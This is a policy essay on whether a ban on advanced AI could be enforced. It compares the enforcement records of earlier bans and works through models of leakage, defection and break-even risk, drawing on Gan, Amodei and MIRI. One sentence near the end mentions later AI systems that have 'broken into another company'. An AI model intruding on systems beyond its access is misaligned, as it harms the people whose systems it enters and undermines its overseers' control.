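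The pause was also short and narrow. Biologists could still do many other experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. *Trust in Science* describes this as refining and partially lifting the ban. A biologist who cheated would have gained little, because scientists build careers on publications, and publishing the experiment would have exposed the violation.

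Researchers complied less reliably as the rewards grew. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave experimental gene therapy to one patient in Israel and another in Italy without his university's approval. He lost research grants and his post as head of department.

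### Babies with edited genes

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their children. Chinese guidelines forbade anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A journalist had just found his entry in a public register of clinical trials, about 18 months after he began recruiting couples, but he had been planning to reveal the births anyway. He went to prison for three years, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

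Creating a baby this way is also illegal in the United States, where Congress uses the annual budget to stop regulators from considering any application to try it. Laboratory work on embryos can continue. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (September 2026) describes the New York laboratory of Origin Genomics, which extracts stem cells from donated embryos and tests gene editors on them. The company's chief executive, Cathy Tie, argues that the technique could spare families from inherited diseases.

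Tie's previous company was one of three start-ups that reporters linked to embryo editing in 2025, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Another, Preventive, has raised about $30 million and says it won't begin human trials until it has established that the method is safe (Business Standard, 2025). The journalist Katherine Long told KQED that Preventive has been looking for a more permissive country, possibly the United Arab Emirates. She couldn't find out whether it would treat American clients there.

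None of this shows that Preventive has broken a law. But a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, has already moved a restricted procedure abroad. In 2016 he announced the birth of a boy from an egg that combined DNA from two women. His team had prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. American regulators sent him a warning letter in 2017.

Most couples with an inherited disease have less reason to evade the ban, because clinics can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Demand for editing would probably be much greater if it could reliably make children more intelligent, as some of its supporters hope.

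### Bitcoin miners who left, and miners who stayed

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. China banned mining in June 2021. Cambridge University researchers had been estimating each country's share of the world's mining power from data supplied by mining pools, which coordinate the work of many miners.

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. The share then dropped to zero in mining pools' data, and the world's mining power fell by 38% in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). But in September China reappeared with more than a fifth of the total. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), miners are unlikely to have built so much hidden capacity in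 a month. Many had probably kept mining and made their machines appear to be in other countries until they felt safer.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's mining map stops in January 2022, and the Centre collected no data on mining power from China for its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), so it has no current figure. The later estimates below come from Hashrate Index, a service run by the mining company Luxor. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) reported the service's 2025 figure, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gave the latest.

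| Date | China's estimated share of bitcoin mining | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% (probably false) | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

China's falling share of the world total makes the ban look more effective than it was, because that total has grown so much. Cambridge's figures imply that Chinese miners made roughly 70 quintillion guesses a second in the spring of 2021. Philpot's estimate for 2026 is about 115 quintillion. The machines have become far more efficient, so China doesn't necessarily have more of them.

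Many of the other miners moved to the United States and Kazakhstan, and the world's mining power had almost fully recovered by December 2021. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled within months of the ban. Power cuts followed, and the Kazakh government raised taxes on miners and began pursuing unregistered ones.

A government can also exempt itself from its own ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet the country's estimated mining power rose by about a fifth between March and June. Philpot, citing a specialist on the country, says the state runs most of the mining there and uses the ban against private operators.

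### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 countries agreed to end its production by 2010. Emissions should then have declined steadily as old foam released its remaining gas, but they rose after 2012 by 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

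Atmospheric scientists reported the global rise in CFC-11 emissions in 2018. The next year, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of it to Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring Chinese provinces. Monitoring stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded jumps in CFC-11 concentration whenever the wind brought air from nearby industrial regions, and those jumps had been getting bigger since 2013. The scientists located the source by simulating how the weather had carried the gas, as the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* explains.

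Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013, which Chemistry World (2019) puts at at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned chemical because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

The Chinese authorities closed some of the illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019), and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their level before 2013. China had good reason to act, because the violators were private firms breaking Chinese law to save a little money, and the government gained nothing from protecting them. Foreign scientists could also keep measuring the air from outside the country, so they would have noticed if the plants had kept emitting.

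### A weapons treaty without inspections

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research on these weapons and allowed site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty from the day it came into force in 1975.

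The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. Many operated under civilian cover, some as part of a supposedly ordinary pharmaceutical organisation, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some factories were ready to produce thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely.

Western governments had suspicions but little proof. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* describes a 1965 CIA study in which the agency suggested that the Soviet Union might have no offensive programme, but admitted how little it knew. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Decisive evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main laboratories, defected to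 Britain.

Exposure did not end the programme. American and British leaders and diplomats raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times, and Gorbachev denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners into the military laboratories, but his negotiators spent years avoiding the visits. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Western aid programmes did, however, gain access to many of the civilian facilities and confirmed that these facilities had turned to legitimate work.

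### Nuclear weapons, with inspections

The nuclear treaties have inspectors, and countries have complied with these treaties better, though far from perfectly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, isn't the only reason, since many countries had a powerful ally to protect them or couldn't afford a bomb.

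International inspectors originally checked only the nuclear material that a country had declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by letting inspectors visit its declared sites while it secretly tried to enrich uranium. Inspectors learned the extent of the project only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A 1997 protocol gave them wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

The treaty also relied on exporters to withhold equipment, but A. Q. Khan evaded their controls. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company connected with uranium enrichment. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, which helped Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty, to build a bomb. From 1987 his network used dealers and workshops in several countries to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

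Western intelligence agencies had been watching Khan's network for some time when officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, but he then spent five years under house arrest. Although Libya had bought thousands of parts and a bomb design, it still had no working enrichment plant.

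START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, counted under agreed rules. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and inspectors visited bases and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory. Both sides had met the limits by December 2001. They argued over details, but neither found that the other was hiding an arsenal.

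START was easier to keep than a ban would be, because both countries still had thousands of warheads. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance, so inspectors did not have to find every one. The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Inspections under a successor treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### AI on the same scale

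The entries for AI in this table are judgements, since nobody has yet had to detect a violation of an AI ban.

| Activity | How visible it is | Who can do it | What a violator gains | Substitute | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Low | Specialist laboratories | An early publication | Other experiments | No known violation |
| Heritable genome editing | Low until someone talks | Skilled embryologists | Fame or fees | Embryo screening, for most couples | About 18 months |
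| Bitcoin mining in China | Medium, through power use | Anyone with machines and cheap power | Income | Mining abroad | Under a year for the national total |
| CFC-11 | High, once in the air | Chemical plants | Lower costs | Legal gases | About 6 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Low | States | A military advantage | Other weapons | 14 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Medium | States with industry or suppliers | Security and influence | A powerful ally | About 10 years for Iraq, 16 for Khan's sales |
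| Missiles under START | High | Two states | A slight advantage | Permitted missiles | No known hidden arsenal |
| AI training at 10²⁶ operations | High in one place, medium if spread out | Large companies and states | Potentially enormous | Existing models | Perhaps months |
| AI training at 10²⁴ operations | Low | Many companies | Smaller, but rising as methods improve | Existing models | Perhaps years |
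| Running a model | Very low | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | Immediate use | Permitted models | Perhaps never |
| AI research | Very low | Thousands of people, and perhaps AI systems | Cheaper or stronger models | Research on safer uses | Perhaps never |

Frontier AI training most resembles uranium enrichment. Both need costly equipment from a few suppliers, and both can serve peaceful purposes. Enrichment is easier to detect, because it leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. A data centre that has deleted its records may leave no trace of what it trained. Model weights are also easy to copy, unlike enriched uranium. If A. Q. Khan had sold Libya model weights instead of centrifuge equipment, Libya would have received a finished product and needed only enough chips to run it.

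Bitcoin mining and AI training both use warehouses full of specialised chips, but a large training run is harder to hide than a mining business of the same size. Mining machines can work independently, so miners lose little by spreading them across many sites. Spreading out a large training run wastes computing power.

The Chinese case still suggests that governments shouldn't rely too heavily on electricity records. Cambridge calculates that 1.74 million modern mining machines, enough to control over half the bitcoin network, would need 6.1 gigawatts. At that efficiency, Philpot's estimate for China implies that illegal miners there draw about 1.7 gigawatts, 40 times what 30,000 H100s would need. Some local officials may know about the mines and tolerate them, but even a state with great power over its electricity grid hasn't stopped the practice in five years. Export controls on AI chips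 have the same weakness because they also depend on local officials in other countries.

Hundreds of small foam factories could use CFC-11, but they depended on far fewer chemical plants for the gas. Closing plants cut off the supply because the factories needed more gas for every batch. A government could not cut off existing users of an open AI model in the same way by acting against its publisher, because someone who has downloaded the model never has to go back to the publisher. Italy's block on ChatGPT was more like closing a chemical plant, since every user depended on OpenAI's servers.

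AI research has most in common with the biology of 1974, when a few people in ordinary laboratories could do the forbidden work. But those biologists shared a fear of the danger, and they would have had to publish to benefit. Many AI researchers doubt that the danger is real, and an AI company can profit from a method while keeping it secret. A pause of several months might still work if the leading researchers supported it and had other work to do.

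The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on insiders to report secret research. It employed thousands of people in dozens of places, yet no senior employee defected for 14 years. Secret AI research could involve far fewer people and would not need pathogen stocks or a test site. But researchers at a private company in a democracy could report a violation without fleeing their country.

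### The violations nobody found

This history probably makes bans look more effective than they were, because it can't include violations that stayed secret. A historian writing in 1988 could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention among the successes, with some doubts about Sverdlovsk. He Jiankui wanted recognition, but a scientist who wanted only to sell the procedure might have kept quiet. Scientists traced part of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China but could not identify the source of up to 10,000 tonnes a year, partly because monitoring stations covered so little of the world.

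The detection times have the same flaw because they cover only detected violations. The average for all violations must be longer, but nobody knows by how much. The 1974 pause has no known violations, but that is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, since a biologist could have done a forbidden experiment, disliked the result and thrown it away.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because famous failures attract more study than compliance. People who obey a ban rarely make news, and a government that considers a secret weapons programme and decides against it may leave no public record.

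The least biased evidence comes from the few times outsiders gained access to a country's secrets regardless of what they expected to find. This happened twice in Iraq. In 1991, inspectors discovered a nuclear programme they had missed for years. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no active programme, although American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was rebuilding one.

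## Whether an evaded ban still reduces risk

Some people would evade a ban on advanced AI, as some have evaded most other bans. The ban could still be worth having if it made a catastrophe less likely. Many opponents expect it to make one more likely, because it would stop developers who obey the law and leave AI development to those who don't.

The case against a ban that some developers evade depends on four claims. Some developers are more careful than others. The careful ones are more likely to obey. Somebody will build the dangerous system regardless of the law, and whoever builds it first will largely determine what happens next. If all this is true, a ban stops the more careful developers while the less careful ones continue. It also moves development away from the employees, journalists and outside testers who can keep some watch on a public company.

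The claim that somebody will build the system anyway matters most. If a ban delayed everyone by 30 years, it would hardly matter which company had been ahead when the ban began.

### How the argument developed

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine *Wired*. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause destruction that had previously required a state, because the products of these technologies could copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He thought verification would be difficult but possible, and cited the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as precedents. The biological weapons treaty was an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union had secretly violated it for years.

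The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in essays and then at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that giving up whole fields would mean losing cures for disease and would take a totalitarian government to enforce. He also argued that it would drive the work underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people and everyone else without the tools to defend themselves. He still accepted narrow limits, such as a rule against machines that can reproduce in the wild.

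Kurzweil's point about defence is strong for biology, because a ban on studying viruses would also stop vaccine research. It is weaker for superintelligence, because if nobody knows how to control such a system, building one first would not protect anyone from a second.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposals of this kind in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all intellectual work. They traced relinquishment to the writer Samuel Butler, who called for a war on machines in 1863. They rejected it as unworkable, partly because they knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. That objection applies better to a permanent ban on AI than to the current proposals. Most of these would let people keep using existing models and would lift the restrictions once developers could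 show that stronger models were safe.

AI companies now use a similar argument to justify their work. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. When several companies reason like this, each one's work gives the others more reason to think that powerful AI is inevitable. A law that bound all of them would remove some of that reason, though it would not restrain a foreign government.

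### How much activity moves elsewhere

Economists who study carbon taxes measure leakage as a rate, and the same definition works for AI:

*L* = increase in the activity elsewhere / decrease where the ban applies

If a ban stops ten large training runs at home and developers abroad start three extra ones in response, *L* is 30% and the world has seven fewer runs. If *L* is 100%, the ban only moves the runs abroad and does not reduce the total.

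A ban with a low leakage rate can still fail to reduce total danger if the runs that move are more dangerous than the ones that stopped. If each run that moves is *d* times as dangerous as one that stopped, total danger falls only when the leakage rate *L* times *d* is less than 1. With *d* = 2, a ban would have to keep leakage below 50%.

Nobody has measured the leakage rate for AI training. Bitcoin mining recovered worldwide within about six months of China's ban, which suggests that leakage can be very high when machines are easy to move and other countries welcome them. Leakage should be lower for frontier training if a few governments control the supply of chips. But the rate is a poor guide to risk if the main fear is a single disaster. Cutting ten training runs to three would greatly reduce the danger if it rose steadily with the number of runs, but wouldn't help if any one run were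 certain to create an uncontrollable system.

### The chance that somebody defects

Suppose that *n* actors could each build the forbidden system, and each one defects with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one defects is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 10% chance of evading a ban, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five actors and 88% with 20. A ban can therefore fail even if each actor is very likely to comply.

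An evader also has to succeed, however. If each defector has a 20% chance of finishing the system before somebody stops it or safety research catches up, *p* in the formula becomes 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The results are much less bleak:

| Actors | Somebody defects | Somebody defects and succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 87% |

The chance that someone evades a ban depends heavily on the number of capable actors, which better training methods would increase every year. It also grows with time. If five states each have a 2% chance of defecting successfully in any year, the chance that at least one does so is 26% over three years, 64% over ten and 95% over 30. This is a serious problem for proposals that might need to last decades.

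In reality, countries wouldn't decide independently. If one country's defection prompted others to follow, defections would cluster. For a given *p*, clustering makes it less likely that at least one country defects but more likely that several defect together, which could start a race.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In their model, several people want to do good, and any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The person who acts is therefore likely to be the one who overestimates it the most.

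For example, suppose an action's true value is −1 and each person's error in estimating it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action good. The chance that at least one person does so is 58% in a group of five and 97% in a group of 20. If the group of five acted only when a majority approved, the chance of acting would fall to about 3%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend deferring to the group in roughly this way.

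The developers most tempted to break a ban would tend to be those who most underestimated the danger, so an evader needn't be malicious. This supports the claim that bans leave AI development to careless developers. But the problem is at least as bad without a ban, since the most optimistic company can then go ahead legally.

### What rivalry does to caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the safety level that team chose.

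In a simple case, two teams know each other's capability, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The team behind has nothing to lose, so it drops all its precautions. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so with a lead of 0.3 it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The paper finds that extra teams and greater hostility can both increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress.

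A ban could help in this model by reducing the number of teams. It could also hurt if it stopped a strong leader and left two closely matched, weaker evaders. If secrecy kept evaders from seeing each other's progress, they would feel less pressure to cut corners, but real evaders might still hurry because they feared inspectors.

### A break-even test

The argument can be reduced to four numbers, each a probability. Let *r*₁ be the risk of catastrophe without a ban, *r*₂ the risk if an evader builds the system, and *r*₀ the risk if everyone waits until safety research is ready. Let *q* be the chance that an evader gets there first. The risk with a ban is then:

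*q* × *r*₂ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₀

As long as *r*₂ is greater than *r*₀, this is lower than *r*₁ when:

*q* < (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*₂ − *r*₀)

With invented values of 10% for *r*₁, 20% for *r*₂ and 2% for *r*₀, the ban reduces risk if *q* is below 8/18, or 44%. In this example an evader is twice as dangerous as the open industry, but the ban would still reduce risk if it failed four times in ten. At *q* = 20%, it would cut the risk from 10% to 5.6%.

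The break-even point moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Assumption changed | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *r*₀ | Ban helps if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 2% | 44% |
| Evader far more dangerous | 10% | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| Evader hardly more dangerous | 10% | 12% | 2% | 80% |
| Waiting achieves little | 10% | 20% | 8% | 17% |
| Open development safer | 5% | 20% | 2% | 17% |
| Open development as dangerous as an evader | 20% | 20% | 2% | 100% |

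The defection model can supply a value for *q*. If 20 actors each have a 10% chance of defecting, *q* stays below 44% as long as each evader's chance of success is under about 29%. With five such actors, the ban passes the test even if every evader succeeds, because the chance that anyone defects is 41%.

Multiplying all three risks by the same amount doesn't change the break-even point. Someone who thinks AI is ten times safer, with risks of 1%, 2% and 0.2%, gets 44% again. This is misleading because it leaves out what a ban costs, including medical advances that come later and inspectors' intrusions on privacy. These costs can go into the test as *c*, the increase in catastrophe risk that a person would accept to avoid them:

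*q* < (*r*₁ − *r*₀ − *c*) / (*r*₂ − *r*₀)

If *c* is three percentage points, the break-even point in the first example falls from 44% to 28%. For the person who thinks the risk is only 1%, the result is negative, so the ban's downsides outweigh its benefits even if everyone obeys it.

A legislature might also repeal the ban before safety research was ready. If open development then resumed with the original risk, *r*₁, repeal would reduce the ban's benefit but not make the ban harmful. The ban would do harm only if the resumed race were more dangerous than the original.

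### A model with a rival that ignores the pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates what happens if a leading country pauses AI development and a rival six months behind keeps going. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Several of the main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe when one country develops AI at full speed. The results are therefore illustrations, and people who think AI is much safer will reject the assumptions behind them.

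| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger from the other | If both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research; the rival races | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

In the middle column, the leader's pause removes most of the risk even though the rival ignores it completely, because the leader uses the time to learn how to make its later models safer and still finishes first. A mutual pause of the same length leaves only slightly less risk, at 27%.

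The leader can afford such a long pause because its rival learns mostly by copying. If *u* is the ratio of copied progress to the rival's own, and both countries were advancing at the same speed, then:

time to catch up / original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

A six-month lead lasts six months when *u* is close to zero. If the rival copies about four-fifths of its progress, *u* is about 4 and the lead lasts twice as long, because the rival runs out of things to copy. Gan inferred the four-fifths figure from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and nobody has measured it. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to gain only about six months.

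The right-hand column is a strong reason for caution. The low figures apply only if the winner can end the danger from its rival, perhaps by intervening against the rival's project. Otherwise the rival eventually finishes its own dangerous system, and the pause achieves little. In that case, if the rival adopted half of the leader's safety advances, the risk with a 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 47%. A government that expects evasion therefore has a good reason to publish what its safety researchers learn, provided doing so doesn't also help others build stronger systems.

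Milder restrictions can backfire in the same model. A monthly limit on the leader's own risk raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule that makes researchers use older models raises it to 87%. Both slow the leader late in the process, when a rival that catches up would have a very capable system. The timing of a slowdown may therefore matter as much as its length.

### Whether evaders would be slower

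Development that evades a ban is usually slower and smaller than open development. An evader pays more for smuggled chips, recruits from a smaller pool and can't openly sell its product to pay for the next one. Rahman estimates that spreading a training run of 10²⁶ operations across thousands of small sites would waste about four-fifths of the computing power. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three Berkeley professors accept that nobody may notice one computer training a small model, but they say that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, an evader would have to convince the world that its machines were doing something else.

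A ban that slows evaders without stopping them works only if safety research finishes before they do. Suppose open development would produce a dangerous system in three years, a secret project would take 12, and safety research would take eight. The ban works in this case because safety research finishes before the secret project. But if the ban also slows safety research, so that it takes 15 years, the secret project finishes first.

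A ban could slow safety research by leaving researchers without stronger models to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He thinks current models are very different and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers could make good progress during a ban by studying the models they already have. It is less clear whether those models would teach them enough to make a superintelligence safe, and supporters of a ban can't yet say how anyone would know.

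### Chips that pile up during a pause

Another objection is that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities instead of a series of smaller steps. Factories would keep making chips while large training runs were banned, and the first developer to resume could use the accumulated chips. Society would then have less time to notice problems and respond.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so there are four times as many chips after a one-year pause and 16 times as many after two years. Research speed doubles each time computing power quadruples. A rival that cheated at the start of a mutual pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The longer the pause lasted, the less time each country would have to respond to cheating, even though neither had improved its models.

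Countries would need stricter monitoring to compensate. With Gan's invented values for what governments gain and pay, both countries still prefer the agreement for about 19 months. This would rise to about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth joining. The exact figures mean little, but the trend is a serious problem for a long pause that doesn't restrict chip production.

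Extra chips could also be used for safety work. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan calculates that a developer who started a year late could follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. Whether it did so would depend on the rules for restarting. Unrestricted competition would produce the jump that critics fear.

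Governments could also stop the supply of training chips from growing. The Berkeley professors propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that only run approved ones, for example by building a model's weights into the hardware. Old training chips would gradually go out of use. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more. They acknowledge that governments would need a thorough count of existing chips, and that the developers of the approved models might become privileged monopolists. Gan assumes that chip supplies keep growing at the same rate, but a ban on training would probably reduce demand for chips somewhat, even without production limits.

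### The comparison with other laws

Supporters of a ban can point out that every law is imperfectly enforced. Some people evade taxes, but no government abolishes taxation as a result. A law can deter many violations even if some go undetected, because a potential violator must weigh the gain against the chance of losing it. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive.

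The comparison with tax has limits, because each person who pays adds to public revenue whatever other people do, while a ban on superintelligence might prevent 99 dangerous projects and still fail completely because of the hundredth. In Gan's example, a country that cheated despite the deterrent would still succeed 68% of the time. Laws against stealing nuclear material are a better comparison, because one successful theft could be disastrous and governments still prefer a small chance of theft to a larger one.

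Deterrence can also fail when the punishment is dangerous. Gan assumes that a country would answer cheating by restarting its own development. If it believed that a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, it might rationally keep its development paused, and its rival would know this. Gan calculates that, starting from that risk, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research has made a race less deadly.

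### Where the main positions differ

According to Common Dreams, Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In terms of the test, he expects a large *q* and *r*₂, a substantial *c*, and an *r*₁ that good practice can reduce.

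Amodei's own estimates make the case closer than this suggests. Scher and colleagues report that he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%. If *r*₁ is 25% and *r*₀ is 2%, a ban would pass the test at any *q* below 61%, even if the evader's system carried a 40% risk, before counting the ban's downsides. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This is a good question because it separates Amodei's worry about evasion from his other two reasons. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't.

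The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI want an enforced worldwide ban, and they agree that a national ban alone would fail. Scher and colleagues, at the Institute, estimate that even a deal between the United States and China would hold for only a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. They consider a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, and they admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They would counter evasion by making *q* small, through control of chips and, if necessary, force.

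In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, favours a coalition of strong countries over a global regulator. The members would ban superintelligence at home and use their control over chips to deter everyone else. Other AI development would continue, including for defence. This narrower ban would give up fewer of AI's benefits but would probably be easier to evade, because legal development could bring a company or state close to superintelligence before it had to break the law.

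Miotti also says that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That claim is too strong if the extra time produces better safety methods. But Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objected, according to Common Dreams, that Amodei's plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. If so, the plan might provide very little extra time.

Some people, including Amodei, would slow AI development at home while using export controls to hold rivals back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants stronger protection against model theft and tighter controls on chips and distillation. Gan's model gives this approach some support. In it, halving the rate at which the rival copies the leader extends a safe pause from 12 months to about 15 and cuts the risk from 29% to 18%, a larger effect than the modeled restrictions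 on the rival's own research have.

Export controls can allow time to reach an agreement, but they may also persuade China that restraint is a way of keeping it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the slowdown proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. A long-term policy that relied on export controls would also have to deal with China's growing ability to make its own chips.

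Others reject restrictions altogether. President Trump has refused to slow down for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion article, argues that limits would protect big companies, which can afford to comply, and might give foreign governments influence over what American AI may say. It also cites OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 because of fears that now look exaggerated. That false alarm is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but GPT-2 was a weak model, and we can infer little from it about later systems that have broken into another company.

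The argument about China depends on what people fear. Someone who thinks Chinese control of a superintelligence would be almost as bad as extinction should include that outcome in *r*₂. If that raises *r*₂ to 60%, the ban in the first example helps only when *q* is below 14%. Miotti replies that a superintelligence would threaten every country, whoever built it. If nobody could control the system, a Chinese one would be no worse than an American one, so *r*₂ would equal *r*₁, and a ban that delayed it would reduce risk even if evasion were quite likely.
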